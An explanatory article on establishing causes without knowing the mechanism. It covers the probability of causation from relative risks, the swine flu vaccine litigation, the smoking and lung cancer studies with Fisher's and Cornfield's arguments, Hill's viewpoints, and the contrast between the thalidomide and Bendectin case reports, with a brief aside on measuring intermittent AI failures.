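# Establishing causes without a known mechanism in drug safety, epidemiology, accident investigation and AI failures

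## Finding a cause without knowing how it works

Causal attribution means deciding what brought about an event, usually a harm such as an illness after a vaccination, a plane crash, or a computer program deleting the wrong files. Investigators often cannot see inside the thing that produced the harm. A doctor rarely observes the chemistry that links a tablet to a patient's rash. The engineers who build a large AI model can read every number in it and still be unable to explain why it wrote a particular sentence. A system is opaque when investigators can observe its inputs and outputs but do not understand its inner workings well enough to explain a given outcome.

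People usually have to decide whether to withdraw a drug, undo a software update or compensate a family before anyone has worked out the mechanism, meaning the parts and steps by which a cause produces its effect. In *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, an overview of the statistical theory for medical researchers, Höfler (2005) holds that one can investigate a causal effect without knowing its mechanism. Knowing the mechanism does help, and some philosophers argue that causal claims in medicine typically need evidence of a mechanism as well as statistics (Russo and Williamson, 2010, *Epistemic Causality and Evidence-Based Medicine*).

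### Whether it can cause the harm, and whether it did

Claims about causes can be general or singular. General causation is the claim that a kind of exposure can cause, or raises the rate of, a kind of outcome. ("Exposure" is epidemiologists' word for any suspected cause, such as a drug, a lack of sleep or a line in an AI model's instructions.) Singular causation, which lawyers call specific causation, is the claim that this exposure caused this outcome in this case. Epidemiologists developed their methods to prove general causation, as *The Swine Flu Vaccine and Guillain-Barré Syndrome* (Freedman and Stark, 1999) points out, but courts more often want to know about the single case.

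In October 1976 the US government began a mass vaccination against swine flu. Within weeks, doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disorder that weakens the muscles, in people who had just been vaccinated. Nobody understood well what causes the syndrome, but researchers at the federal Center for Disease Control could still count cases. They estimated about 0.22 cases per million people per week among the unvaccinated, against nearly 3.5 per million in the third week after vaccination. The government stopped the programme in December. According to NEJM Clinician, the risk of the more severe form of the syndrome was 4.0 to 7.8 times the usual risk in the six weeks after the injection. There was no longer serious doubt that the vaccine could cause the syndrome.

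In *Cook v. United States*, Judge Schwarzer (1982) ruled against three people who had fallen ill between twelve and a half and thirteen and a half weeks after their injections. The government had already accepted liability for every case that began within ten weeks, and both sides agreed that the vaccine could cause the disease. But about half of the roughly 1,000 cases reported that winter were in people who had never been vaccinated, so some vaccinated people must have fallen ill for the same unknown reasons as the unvaccinated. Proof of general causation therefore did not settle whether the vaccine had caused these three cases.

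### What would have happened otherwise

The claim that a vaccine caused a patient's illness depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the patient had skipped the injection and all else had stayed the same. In *The Probability of Causation*, Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017) take such a claim to mean that the exposure and the outcome both occurred, and that the outcome would not have occurred without the exposure. They add that the question stays vague until someone says what would have replaced the exposure. If a woman had not taken two aspirins, she might have taken none, or three, or some paracetamol.

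Nobody can observe the same person at the same moment with and without the injection, so investigators compare people who had it with people who didn't. The background rate is the rate of the outcome among people without the exposure, which was 0.22 per million per week in the government's figures. The relative risk, or RR, is the rate among people with the exposure divided by the background rate. It was about 16 at the peak in the third week.

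The comparison works only if the two groups would have fared alike under the same treatment. Confounding occurs when another factor influences both the exposure and the outcome, which distorts the comparison. For example, people with very bad headaches are more likely to take aspirin and less likely to be better in an hour, so simply comparing takers with non-takers will make aspirin look weaker than it is. Assigning aspirin at random removes the problem, because severity can then no longer influence who takes it. Researchers usually can't do this with suspected harms, because they may not knowingly expose people to a poison. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter written for American judges, explains that they must instead observe people who exposed themselves or were exposed by chance, and allow for the differences as best they can.

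### From a rate to a single case

A relative risk describes groups. There is nonetheless a bridge from it to the single case, and Schwarzer works it through in a footnote. Suppose that in one week fifty cases of the syndrome arise among a million unvaccinated people, and a hundred among a million people who had the injection nine weeks earlier. Fifty of those hundred would have fallen ill anyway. The vaccine accounts for the other fifty, so the chance that it caused any given one of the hundred cases is 50%. More generally, for each case in the unexposed group an equally large exposed group has RR cases, of which RR − 1 are extra:

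probability that the exposure caused an exposed case = (RR − 1)/RR

With a relative risk of 1.5 this comes to 0.5/1.5, or 33%. A relative risk of 2 gives 50%, and one of 10 gives 90%. These figures hold only if there is no confounding and the exposure does not prevent the outcome in anyone.

A civil court decides whether a claim is more likely true than not, so some American courts have treated a relative risk above 2, which implies a probability above 50%, as enough for a jury to find that the exposure caused the plaintiff's disease. The government based its ten-week limit on the same arithmetic. In its figures, the rate among the vaccinated fell below twice the background rate shortly before the tenth week. For seasonal flu vaccines, the NHS's *Risk of Guillain Barre syndrome after seasonal influenza vaccination* gives a relative incidence of 1.52 in the six weeks after the injection, which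 implies a 34% probability that the vaccine caused a given case in that period. Allowing only for sampling error, the relative incidence could be anywhere from 1.17 to 1.99, and the probability anywhere from 15% to just under 50%.

The three plaintiffs' case depended on the background rate. One of their experts, an economist named Bear, put the rate of the syndrome thirteen to eighteen weeks after vaccination at 0.79 per million per week and the background rate at 0.24, which gives a relative risk of 3.3 and a 70% probability that the vaccine caused a given case. But seven studies had produced background rates from 0.19 to 0.44, and Schwarzer saw no good reason to pick one of them. With a background rate of 0.44, the relative risk falls to 1.8 and the probability to 44%. For a patient who fell ill in the third week, even the highest background rate gives a relative risk of about 8 and a probability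 of 87%.

The 0.79 was itself shaky. Bear counted only nine cases that had begun twelve weeks or more after the injection among the vaccinated cases reported after the programme's last week. He had scaled the late figures up because he assumed doctors were by then reporting only about 38% of cases among the vaccinated. The government's expert, an epidemiologist named Mack, thought publicity and the prospect of compensation had made doctors more likely to report late cases in vaccinated people than cases in the unvaccinated. Neither side could measure this. When the relative risk is near 2, small counting errors are enough to change the verdict.

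### Why the formula gives a minimum

The formula gives an exact answer only if the exposure never prevents the outcome. Dawid and his co-authors show why with an imaginary trial of aspirin for headache, where the outcome is recovery. Of every 100 people who take aspirin, 30 recover, compared with 12 of every 100 who do not. The relative risk is 2.5, so the formula gives 60%. This assumes that 12 of the 30 would have recovered anyway and that aspirin caused the other 18 recoveries, which are 60% of the 30.

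If aspirin prolongs the headache in some people, some of the 12 who would have recovered without it do not recover with it, and more of the 30 who recover with it were cured by it. In the extreme case, aspirin would have kept all 12 ill and cured all 30. The trial would give the same percentages. So the probability that aspirin cured a particular person who recovered after taking it lies between 60% and 100%. A larger trial of the same kind would not narrow this range, because no one can be observed both with and without aspirin for the same headache.

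In general, then, (RR − 1)/RR is a lower bound on the probability that the exposure caused the case. The upper bound is the share of unexposed people who escape the outcome divided by the share of exposed people who suffer it, capped at 100%. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) credits both bounds to the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland. For a disease that strikes a few people in a million, the upper bound is always 100%, so a relative risk of 1.5 puts the probability anywhere between 33% and 100%. A relative risk above 2 shows that the exposure more likely than not caused the case, but a relative risk below 2 does not show that the exposure probably didn't cause it, a point *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) also makes. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) therefore describes the courts' threshold as conservative.

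Flu vaccine is a plausible instance of this. The study that the NHS summarises also found that the syndrome was nearly 16 times as frequent in the six weeks after a medical visit for influenza. The vaccine may well prevent the syndrome in some people by keeping them from catching flu, while causing it in others. If so, the vaccine causes more cases than one would infer from the difference in rates, and the 34% is too low.

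The figure shifts in the same direction when an exposure makes harm come sooner. Courts count an exposure as a cause if, without it, the outcome would have come later or not at all. If a drug gave every user at sixty a disease that each would otherwise have had at sixty-five, users and non-users would fall ill equally often over their lifetimes. The relative risk would be 1 and the formula would give zero, although the drug brought forward every user's illness. *Causality and Association* (2007) notes that this error favours the defendant. According to Green and colleagues, epidemiological studies of most chronic diseases of adulthood cannot distinguish hastened cases from cases that would not otherwise have occurred.

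All of this applies when investigators know only that a person resembles the people in the study. A relative risk is an average, and it can combine very different risks. Green and colleagues quote an example in which an overall relative risk of 1.5 combines a fivefold risk in a tenth of the population with a 1.1-fold risk in everyone else. The formula gives 80% for a patient known to belong to the vulnerable tenth and 9% for any other patient. The 33% calculated from the overall relative risk is badly wrong for both, though it may be the best figure available to an investigator who doesn't know which group a patient belongs to.

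### Failures that come and go

Many opaque systems fail only some of the time. A failure is probabilistic if the same input leads to it on some runs and not on others. AI chatbots commonly behave this way because the software picks each successive word by a weighted random draw, so the same request can produce a harmless answer one time and a dangerous one the next. Differences between patients produce a similar pattern, in which most people tolerate a drug and a few do not. Höfler distinguishes real randomness from variation due to unmeasured factors, but remarks that the distinction makes little practical difference in systems as complex as those of medicine.

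Suppose a model carries out a harmful instruction in 1 run out of 100, and has just done so. This failure proves that the model can fail but gives almost no idea how often, since it is compatible with a rate of one in a thousand or one in two. It also does not show which part of the input mattered, if any did. An engineer who reruns the same input once will see nothing wrong 99 times out of 100. A hundred reruns will all show no failure more than a third of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). It takes about 300 runs without a failure before a rate of 1 in 100 becomes hard to believe.

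Removing a suspicious line from the input and seeing the failure stop is weak evidence if it rests on one retry. If the line had been doubling the failure rate from 0.5% to 1%, a single run without it would come out clean 99.5% of the time. If the line had nothing to do with the failure, the run would still come out clean 99% of the time, so one clean run barely helps the engineer tell these cases apart. Running the input many times with the line and many times without it is more useful, because it measures an exposed rate and a background rate. Forty failures in 1,000 runs with the line and ten in 1,000 without it would give a relative risk of 4. The line would then have caused at least 75% of the failures that occurred in its presence. These counts can't establish more than that about the one run that did the damage.

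### Contributing causes and root causes

Almost no harm has only one cause. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe a disease as the result of a set of component causes that together produce it, but would not if any one were missing. Several sets may produce the same disease, and a component may belong to only one set or to all of them.

A necessary condition for a kind of harm is a component that belongs to every set of components that can produce it. Höfler takes the example of cholera from Rothman. If every route to the disease includes drinking contaminated water, nobody gets cholera without drinking the water, but many people drink it and stay well. A contributing cause is a component of the set that produced the harm in a particular case. It acts together with other components and need not be necessary for harms of that kind. The usual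 test for a contributing cause is the counterfactual, whether the harm would have occurred without it. That test fails when a second cause would have produced the same harm anyway.

Because contributing causes work together, their shares do not have to add up to 100%. Green and colleagues put the relative risk of lung cancer at about 10 for smoking, about 5 for asbestos, and 50 or more for the two combined. If a man had both exposures and a relative risk of 50, his risk without the cigarettes would have been 5 times the background rate, so the probability that smoking was a cause of his cancer is at least 90%. Without the asbestos, his risk would have been 10 times the background rate, so the probability for asbestos is at least 80%. Both figures can be right because most such cancers needed both exposures. For this reason, Dawid and his co-authors recommend saying "a cause" rather than "the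 cause".

In accident reports and engineering, "root cause" usually means the contributing cause that, if corrected, would prevent the harm from happening again, or the earliest one that somebody could have done something about. Choosing it requires a judgement about what people can change, as well as evidence about what made a difference. A factory inspector investigating the man's death would probably name the asbestos, while his doctor would probably name the cigarettes, and both answers would be consistent with the relative risks.

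## How statistics established that smoking causes lung cancer

Doctors in England and Wales attributed 612 deaths to lung cancer in 1922 and 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis probably explained part of the rise. For the rest, researchers suspected either tobacco or more air pollution from car exhausts, tarred roads and gasworks. They concluded that tobacco was the cause before anyone could explain how smoke caused tumours.

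### Patients in twenty London hospitals

In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950), the physician Richard Doll and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill compared 709 lung cancer patients with 709 patients who had other diseases. For each lung cancer patient, interviewers also questioned a patient without cancer, of the same sex and roughly the same age, usually in the same hospital. This was a case-control study, which starts from the outcome and looks back for the exposure. Such studies suit rare diseases because researchers don't have to follow thousands of healthy people for years until enough of them fall ill.

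Anyone who had ever smoked a cigarette a day for a year counted as a smoker. The results for men were:

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Men with lung cancer | 647 | 2 |
| Men with other diseases | 622 | 27 |

These counts do not give a relative risk directly, because Doll and Hill had themselves decided how many people with and without cancer to interview. They do give an odds ratio, which is the odds that a man with cancer had smoked divided by the odds that a man without cancer had:

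(647/2) ÷ (622/27) ≈ 14

For a rare disease the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, so men who smoked appeared to have about 14 times the risk of non-smokers. Because only two of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, sampling error means the figure could be from about 3 to 59. Among women, 41 of the 60 with lung cancer had smoked, against 28 of the 60 without, which gives an odds ratio of only 2.5.

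Nearly all the men smoked, so the amount they smoked was also informative. Among male smokers, 26.0% of those with lung cancer smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of those without it.

The interviewers almost always knew which patients had cancer, and they might have questioned those patients harder about smoking. Doll and Hill could test for this because the hospitals had wrongly identified 209 of the patients interviewed as having lung cancer. If the interviewers' beliefs about who had the disease had inflated the answers, these patients would have looked like heavy smokers too, but their answers resembled those of the other patients without lung cancer.

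Doll and Hill then considered two further explanations. Lung cancer could not have led people to smoke, because the patients had always started smoking before their symptoms began. Nor could Doll and Hill think of a common cause that would make a person smoke and also produce a tumour 20 to 50 years later. They concluded that smoking was an important factor in causing the disease, but said they had no evidence about which substance was responsible. The only carcinogen then known to be in tobacco smoke was arsenic, which might have come from insecticide sprayed on the crop.

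Among the smokers, 61.6% of the lung cancer patients said they inhaled, compared with 67.2% of the others, although one would expect inhaling to increase the harm. The difference disappeared in a larger comparison, but inhaling still did not appear to increase the risk.

### Following the doctors

A case-control study relies on what sick people remember. To avoid this, Doll and Hill asked doctors about their smoking in advance and waited to see who died. In 1951 the British Medical Association sent a questionnaire to every doctor in Britain, and 34,440 men replied, according to Doll and Peto (1976), in *Mortality in relation to smoking*. This design also gave death rates directly. Hill (1965), in *The Environment and Disease*, reports these annual rates for lung cancer:

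| Cigarettes a day | Deaths per 1,000 doctors | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 1 |
| 1–14 | 0.57 | 8 |
| 15–24 | 1.39 | 20 |
| 25 or more | 2.27 | 32 |

### Fisher's objection and Cornfield's answer

The doctors had not been randomly assigned to smoke or not. R. A. Fisher, the statistician who had pioneered random assignment in experiments, thought this left open whether smoking caused lung cancer. In a 1957 letter quoted in *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2014), he suggested that smoking and lung cancer "are both influenced by a common cause, in this case the individual genotype". *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions* (Schield, 1999) reports that 51% of Fisher's pairs of fraternal twins differed clearly in their smoking, compared with 24% of his identical pairs. Genes therefore probably influence who smokes, but the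 twin data provide no evidence that the same genes cause cancer. Following more doctors for longer could not have ruled out Fisher's explanation, because any such genes would still have been more common among the smokers.

In 1959 the American statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues asked how strong a hidden factor would have to be. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a factor X, which is commoner among smokers, causes the extra cancers. The gap between smokers and non-smokers is then widest if only people with X ever get lung cancer. In that case each group's cancer rate is proportional to the share of its members who have X, and the relative risk equals the ratio of the two shares. If people without X sometimes get the disease as well, the same background risk is added to both groups, which brings the ratio closer to 1. So to explain away a relative risk of r,

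share of smokers with X ÷ share of non-smokers with X ≥ r

The early follow-up studies had found r to be roughly 9. For X to explain an association that strong, at least 45% of smokers must have it if 5% of non-smokers do, and at least 90% of smokers must have it if 10% of non-smokers do. If more than about 11% of non-smokers have X, it cannot explain the association even if every smoker has it.

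These are minimum requirements, and a realistic factor would have to meet stricter ones. Suppose X multiplies the risk of lung cancer by ten and 10% of non-smokers have X. The average risk among non-smokers is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times that of a person without X. Even if every smoker had X, it would produce a relative risk of only 10/1.9, or about 5.3. As Ding and VanderWeele explain, X must also raise the risk of cancer at least r-fold. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) considers a study with a relative risk of 10.73. If X were 10.73 times as common among smokers and multiplied the risk of cancer by 10.73, smoking would still have to raise the risk at least 1.91-fold. The E-value, a later measure that *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) connects to Cornfield's idea, is the minimum strength X's links to smoking and to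 cancer would need to explain the whole association, if both links were equally strong. It equals r + √(r(r − 1)), which is about 17.5 when r is 9.

Cornfield's team estimated that heavy smokers had about 60 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. If some other factor X explained this difference instead of smoking, X would have to be at least 60 times as common among heavy smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody had proposed a plausible candidate for X, and according to Schield, Fisher never replied.

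Fisher was partly right, since researchers confirmed in 2012 that variants on chromosome 15 affect both smoking and, separately, the risk of lung cancer. But *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) notes that among people who smoke the same amount, those with two copies of the risk variant have only 1.7 times the odds of lung cancer of those with none. That effect is far too weak to explain a ninefold risk.

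A hidden factor can produce even a large association. Zhang and Small contrast smoking with a 1976 study of vitamin C by Ewan Cameron and Linus Pauling, in which terminal cancer patients who took the vitamin lived about 210 days, compared with 50 days for similar patients who did not. Randomised trials later found no benefit. Doctors had apparently judged the vitamin C patients to be terminally ill at a much earlier stage of the disease. Investigators can use Cornfield's inequality to calculate how strong a hidden factor must be to explain an association, but they need knowledge of the subject to judge whether such a factor exists.

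Cornfield's team tested another objection by working out what it predicted. The physician and statistician Joseph Berkson had suggested that the non-smokers in the follow-up studies might have been unusually healthy. If their good health at the start explained the whole gap in death rates, the gap should have narrowed over the years, but it widened. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, likens this reasoning to using a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under each explanation. He concedes that the team could not fully refute every objection, but considers their explanation much more likely than any alternative.

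### Hill's nine viewpoints

In a lecture in January 1965, Hill listed nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal. He drew examples from many diseases and trades, and returned to smoking as an example under several of the nine.

1. Strength. Smokers died of lung cancer at nine or ten times the rate of non-smokers, and Hill thought that any other cause of such a gap should be easy to detect. Smokers' rate of death from coronary thrombosis was at most double, which some difference in diet or exercise might more easily explain.
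2. Consistency. Different researchers using different methods should reach broadly the same answer. By 1964 the US Surgeon General's committee had a combined odds ratio of 5.43 from 25 case-control studies and a mortality ratio of 10.8 from seven follow-up studies, according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*. It rejected two tobacco company studies that had found no excess deaths, partly because they had no record of which workers smoked.
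3. Specificity. The exposure should go with a particular disease. In 1950 Doll and Hill had found no link between smoking and the other cancers they examined. But by the time of Doll and Hill (1964), in *Mortality in Relation to Smoking*, the follow-up of doctors had linked it to seven causes of death. Hill answered that a 900–1,000% increase in lung cancer was still specific if other causes of death rose by 50% at most.
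4. Temporality. The cause must come before the effect, as smoking did among the London patients.
5. Biological gradient. More exposure should bring more disease. The doctors' death rates rose steadily with the number of cigarettes.
6. Plausibility. It helps if known biology makes the claim believable. In 1950 it offered little beyond the arsenic.
7. Coherence. The claim should not conflict with what is known about the disease. Lung cancer had increased as smoking had, and it was commoner in men, who smoked more. By 1965 researchers had also found changes in the airways of smokers, and had isolated substances from smoke that caused skin cancer in laboratory animals.
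8. Experiment. Removing the exposure should reduce the harm. Cancer Research UK's *50-year tobacco study shows smokers lose a decade of life* (2004) reports that stopping at 50 halved the doctors' excess risk and that stopping at 30 avoided almost all of it. The doctors chose for themselves whether to stop, so this was not a true experiment.
9. Analogy. Similar causes may have similar effects. Hill's example was thalidomide, a drug that had caused birth defects, which he thought should make doctors readier to suspect other drugs in pregnancy. For smoking, an obvious analogy is soot, which had given chimney sweeps cancer of the scrotum.

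Hill said that none of his nine criteria could be required, though people often credit him with making an exception for temporality. That exception comes from later epidemiologists. *The Bradford Hill Criteria Don't Hold Up* (Rafi, 2018) quotes a textbook in which Rothman, Greenland and Lash call temporal order inarguable, since a cause has to precede its effect. They add that if the disease came first in some cases, this rules out the exposure as the cause only in those cases.

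Hill did not require a suspected cause to be biologically plausible, because plausibility "depends upon the biological knowledge of the day". Lice carry typhus, but in the nineteenth century one essayist thought it absurd for a ship's passenger to blame his typhus on the vermin on other people's bodies.

Hill's most striking example of a cause established without a known mechanism was a nickel refinery in South Wales. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of its about one thousand workers and pensioners died of lung cancer and 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses. At national rates, the expected numbers were one and less than one. Deaths from other causes were close to normal. All the excess deaths were among men who worked in the chemical processes, and there was no excess among men hired after the refinery made changes in 1923. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, but Hill doubted that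 anyone would hesitate to accept this evidence as proof of a serious hazard.

Austin Bradford Hill thought the evidence needed for action should depend on the consequences of being wrong. Slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, but he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes they enjoyed.

### Why the list does not work as a checklist

Savitz, Pearce and Rothman (2025) object in *Hill's Considerations Are Not Causal Criteria* that researchers still score associations against the nine viewpoints and add up the results. Counterexamples are easy to find, and Rafi collects several from the textbook. Down's syndrome is strongly associated with being a later-born child, but only because mothers of later-born children tend to be older. Blood transfusions cause HIV infection only where donors carry the virus, so studies in different places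 could get different results even though the effect is real. Draining a swamp reduces malaria, which would seem to confirm the old theory that bad air causes it.

Adding up scores also risks counting the same error several times. For example, a mother's age can make the association between birth order and Down's syndrome strong, consistent and graded. Savitz and colleagues prefer to estimate directly how much each possible bias could distort a result, and to compare studies whose methods have different weaknesses. Cornfield's calculation was an early step towards this approach.

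*Assessing causality in epidemiology*, by Shimonovich and colleagues, compares the viewpoints with causal diagrams, the sets of component causes that Rothman and Greenland describe, and GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of evidence. All three approaches rely on counterfactual comparisons, explicitly or not, which helps explain when a viewpoint should count. Treating the virus as a missing component explains the inconsistency in the transfusion example, because transfusion makes no difference to who becomes infected where no donor has the virus.

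Hill's viewpoints remain useful for organising judgement if each is used to test a rival explanation. Hill said they were meant to help people decide whether anything else could explain the facts equally well. For smoking, temporal order ruled out the possibility that cancer had led people to smoke, and the strength of the association made Fisher's hidden gene very hard to believe. Agreement between case-control and follow-up studies made it unlikely that faulty memories had produced the link, while specificity and analogy added much less to the case.

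### What the death rates leave open about one patient

The evidence establishes that smoking greatly raises the rate of lung cancer in a population, and that fewer people would die of it if fewer smoked. For a single patient, it gives only a probability that smoking was the cause. Applying the formula (RR − 1)/RR to the doctors' relative risks gives a probability of at least 88% that smoking caused a fatal lung cancer in a man who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, and at least 97% in one who smoked 25 or more. Both figures are far above the courts' 50% threshold, so small counting errors would not change the verdict, although they could in the swine flu cases.

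Death rates still cannot identify which smokers died of lung cancer because they smoked. *Mortality from Lung Cancer among Non-smokers* (Doll, 1953) observes that every study had found the disease in non-smokers too. On the simplest reading of the doctors' figures, about 1 in 32 of the lung cancer deaths among the heaviest smokers would have happened even if they had not smoked.

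## Case reports on thalidomide and Bendectin, one right and one wrong

In 1961 two doctors identified thalidomide as a cause of birth defects using evidence from a few dozen babies, whereas Doll and Hill had interviewed more than 1,400 patients to show that smoking was linked to lung cancer. The two doctors began with case reports, which describe individual patients who came to harm after an exposure and have no comparison group. Case reports also turned many people against another pregnancy drug, Bendectin, but large studies then found no sign that it harmed babies.

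### A defect that doctors had hardly ever seen

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors later prescribed it for nausea in pregnancy. In May 1961 William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, delivered two babies three weeks apart with nearly identical deformities. Both died within days. According to EDSITEment, an educational website, he had seen nothing as severe in seven years of delivering babies. He had seen three such children by the time he suspected the drug, according to a lecture by the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz in Whonamedit's *Widukind Lenz*.

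McBride's three-paragraph letter to *The Lancet*, which UNSW Embryology's *William McBride* (2016) reprints, appeared on 16 December. It reported multiple severe abnormalities in "almost 20%" of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, but didn't say how many babies or mothers there were. A rate of 20% could mean only three affected babies out of fifteen. McBride ended by asking whether readers had seen anything similar.

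Lenz had reached the same conclusion in Hamburg. According to the James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect*, his first clue was that the mother of one malformed baby had felt tingling and weakness in her hands and feet while taking the drug. He first suspected thalidomide on 11 November and telephoned a warning to Grünenthal on 16 November. The company withdrew the drug ten days later, after press reports. Lenz had found that 41 of 46 mothers of affected babies had taken thalidomide in early pregnancy, as Sydney University Press recounts.

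The significance of that figure depends on how many other mothers took the drug, but it is alarming at almost any realistic rate of use. The odds that the mother of an affected baby had taken thalidomide were 41 to 5, or about 8. If half of other mothers had taken it, the odds ratio would be about 8. If one in ten had, it would be about 74.

The kind of defect mattered as much as these odds. Many of the babies had phocomelia, in which the long bones of the limbs fail to develop and the hands or feet grow close to the trunk. Phocomelia was so rare that a doctor who saw two cases in a month had good reason to look for a cause. In *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, Lenz and Knapp (1962) reported that 0.17% of newborns in Hamburg had defects of the new type and that other defects had not become more common. If about 3% of babies normally have some defect, the epidemic raised the total only to about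 3.17%. Someone who counted all birth defects together could easily have missed the increase.

Lenz and Knapp also found that the drug did its damage between the 27th and 40th days after conception. The geography of the cases also pointed to thalidomide. West Germany had thousands of affected babies and East Germany had none. Canada had more than 150, while the United States, where the drug never went on general sale, had almost none. An infection or an inherited disorder would be unlikely to follow those borders. Without explaining how the drug stunted limbs, Lenz and Knapp concluded that several independent statistical estimates left no reasonable doubt that thalidomide was the cause.

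Even so, the first child known to have been harmed by thalidomide was born on Christmas Day 1956, and more than four years passed before McBride became suspicious.

### Millions of coincidences

Bendectin was a tablet for nausea and vomiting in pregnancy that combined an antihistamine with vitamin B6 and, in its early versions, a drug for spasms. *Bendectin* (Brent, 1995), a review by a paediatrician who had testified for the defence in four lawsuits over the drug, reports that American doctors prescribed it in 10% to 30% of pregnancies in the 1970s. Some doctors described individual babies with limb defects whose mothers had taken it. Hundreds of families suspected the drug, and their reasoning seemed similar to McBride's. The manufacturer, facing lawsuits, stopped production in 1983.

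With a drug this popular, chance alone guarantees a vast number of such stories. Suppose that 30% of pregnant women take it and that 3% of babies have a birth defect whatever their mothers take. Then, in every million births,

1,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.03 = 9,000

babies will have both the exposure and a defect, even if the drug is harmless. Brent estimates that women took Bendectin in 30 million pregnancies. He calculates that about 10,000 of the babies would have had missing or shortened limbs by chance alone, and about 240,000 would have had heart defects. In each of these families the tablets really did come before the defect.

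Researchers had to compare rates to learn whether Bendectin added to these numbers. *Bendectin and birth defects* (McKeigue, Lamm and colleagues, 1994) pooled 16 cohort studies, which follow exposed and unexposed groups, and 11 case-control studies. The relative risk of any defect after exposure in the first three months of pregnancy was 0.95, with a confidence interval of 0.88 to 1.04. The relative risk was 1.11 for limb defects alone and 0.81 for cleft lip and palate, neither clearly different from 1.

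National rates of birth defects supported the same conclusion. If Bendectin had doubled the risk of a limb defect while 30% of mothers were taking it, the national rate would have been 1.3 times the rate without the drug, and should have dropped by almost a quarter when sales ended. Kutcher, Engle and colleagues (2003), in *Bendectin and birth defects. II*, examined American rates of specific defects from 1970 to 1992 and found no changes that matched the end of Bendectin use. Trends like these are strong evidence against a large effect, though they can't reveal a small one.

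The alleged victims also had very different defects. Brent lists defects that plaintiffs blamed on Bendectin, including cleft lip, deafness, club feet, a tumour of the vagina and several hereditary conditions. Drugs that damage embryos usually produce a recognisable group of defects, as thalidomide did, and neither side's experts had identified one for Bendectin.

The two men who had exposed the harm from thalidomide testified on opposite sides over Bendectin, Lenz for the manufacturer and McBride for the families. An Australian tribunal later found that McBride had falsified data in research on another drug. He had been right about thalidomide on slender evidence, but that did not show whether he was right about Bendectin.

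No study can show that Bendectin never harmed a baby. With a 3% background rate, the upper limit of 1.04 still allows about 1.2 extra defects per 1,000 exposed pregnancies. But the studies do show that when a baby has a defect, the mother's earlier use of the drug is almost no evidence that the drug caused it.

### When three cases are enough

How many cases should worry a doctor therefore depends on how many would be expected by coincidence. If coincidental cases arise independently of one another and λ is the number expected, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing exactly k of them:

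P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Take a defect that affects 1 baby in 20,000, and a doctor who knows of 1,000 women who took a drug. The expected number of coincidental cases is 1,000/20,000 = 0.05. The probability of three or more is

1 − e^(−0.05) × (1 + 0.05 + 0.05²/2) ≈ 0.00002

or about 2 in 100,000. Now suppose instead that the doctor counts every kind of birth defect, at a background rate of 3%. The expected number is 30, and three extra cases would bring it to 33. Chance alone produces 33 or more nearly a third of the time. The same three injured babies are powerful evidence in the first calculation and invisible in the second.

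If McBride did have three affected babies from about fifteen exposed women, his evidence was stronger still. Even at Hamburg's rate of 0.17%, which thalidomide had raised, the expected number of cases among fifteen women is 0.026, and the probability of three or more is about 3 in a million.

These small probabilities are easy to get wrong, because calculating them requires complete counts of the cases and the people exposed. If the three reports came from a million users instead of 1,000, the expected number of coincidental cases would be 50, and three reports would suggest only that most cases had gone unreported. Often nobody knows how many people took the drug. Doctors also report selectively, and publicity can skew what they report, as it may have done in the swine flu cases.

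A subtler error is to choose the hypothesis after seeing the cases. If each of 500 hospitals could notice a cluster in any of 100 pairings of a drug with a rare defect, there are 50,000 chances for a coincidence. If the probability of three or more cases by luck is 2 in 100,000 for each pairing at each hospital, then on average one hospital will see such a cluster. Its doctors will naturally write it up, and the other 499 hospitals will have nothing to publish.

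Large studies have this problem too. One study Brent reviews followed 31,564 newborns in California and found the same overall risk of major defects with and without Bendectin. But it tested 58 kinds of defect separately, and three were significantly more common among exposed babies, two of them with odds ratios of 5.3. Brent considers this exactly what chance would produce, since 5% of 58 is 2.9. That comparison slightly favors the drug, because about half of the chance findings should make it look protective, leaving only 1.45 expected to make it look harmful. Even so, three or more harmful findings would occur by chance about 18% of the time if the tests were independent.

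The remedy is to test the suspicion on cases that did not prompt it. In 1979 Kenneth Rothman and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.8 for Bendectin and congenital heart disease, with a lower confidence limit of 1.2. In a study published in 1985, Rothman and a colleague found an odds ratio of 1.09, which is compatible with no effect. The suspicion about thalidomide held up in new cases. Lenz's Hamburg babies were not the ones that had alarmed McBride, and other doctors soon provided further confirmation.

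Passing such a test rules out chance, but another cause that the patients share could still explain the cluster. For thalidomide, the best evidence against another cause was the sharp change in the number of cases at national borders.

### Reports that can stand on their own

First reports of side effects are correct more often than the Bendectin affair might suggest. *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* followed up 47 of them and judged 35 to be clearly correct. All 28 reports that had reasonable support when they appeared were later verified, compared with only seven of the 19 that lacked it. The paper recommends looking for features such as an immediate reaction, damage where the drug entered the body, the return of the illness when the patient takes the drug again, and the repeated occurrence of very rare events.

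Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, go further. They describe four classes of report that can establish, without any further study, that a drug harmed a particular patient:

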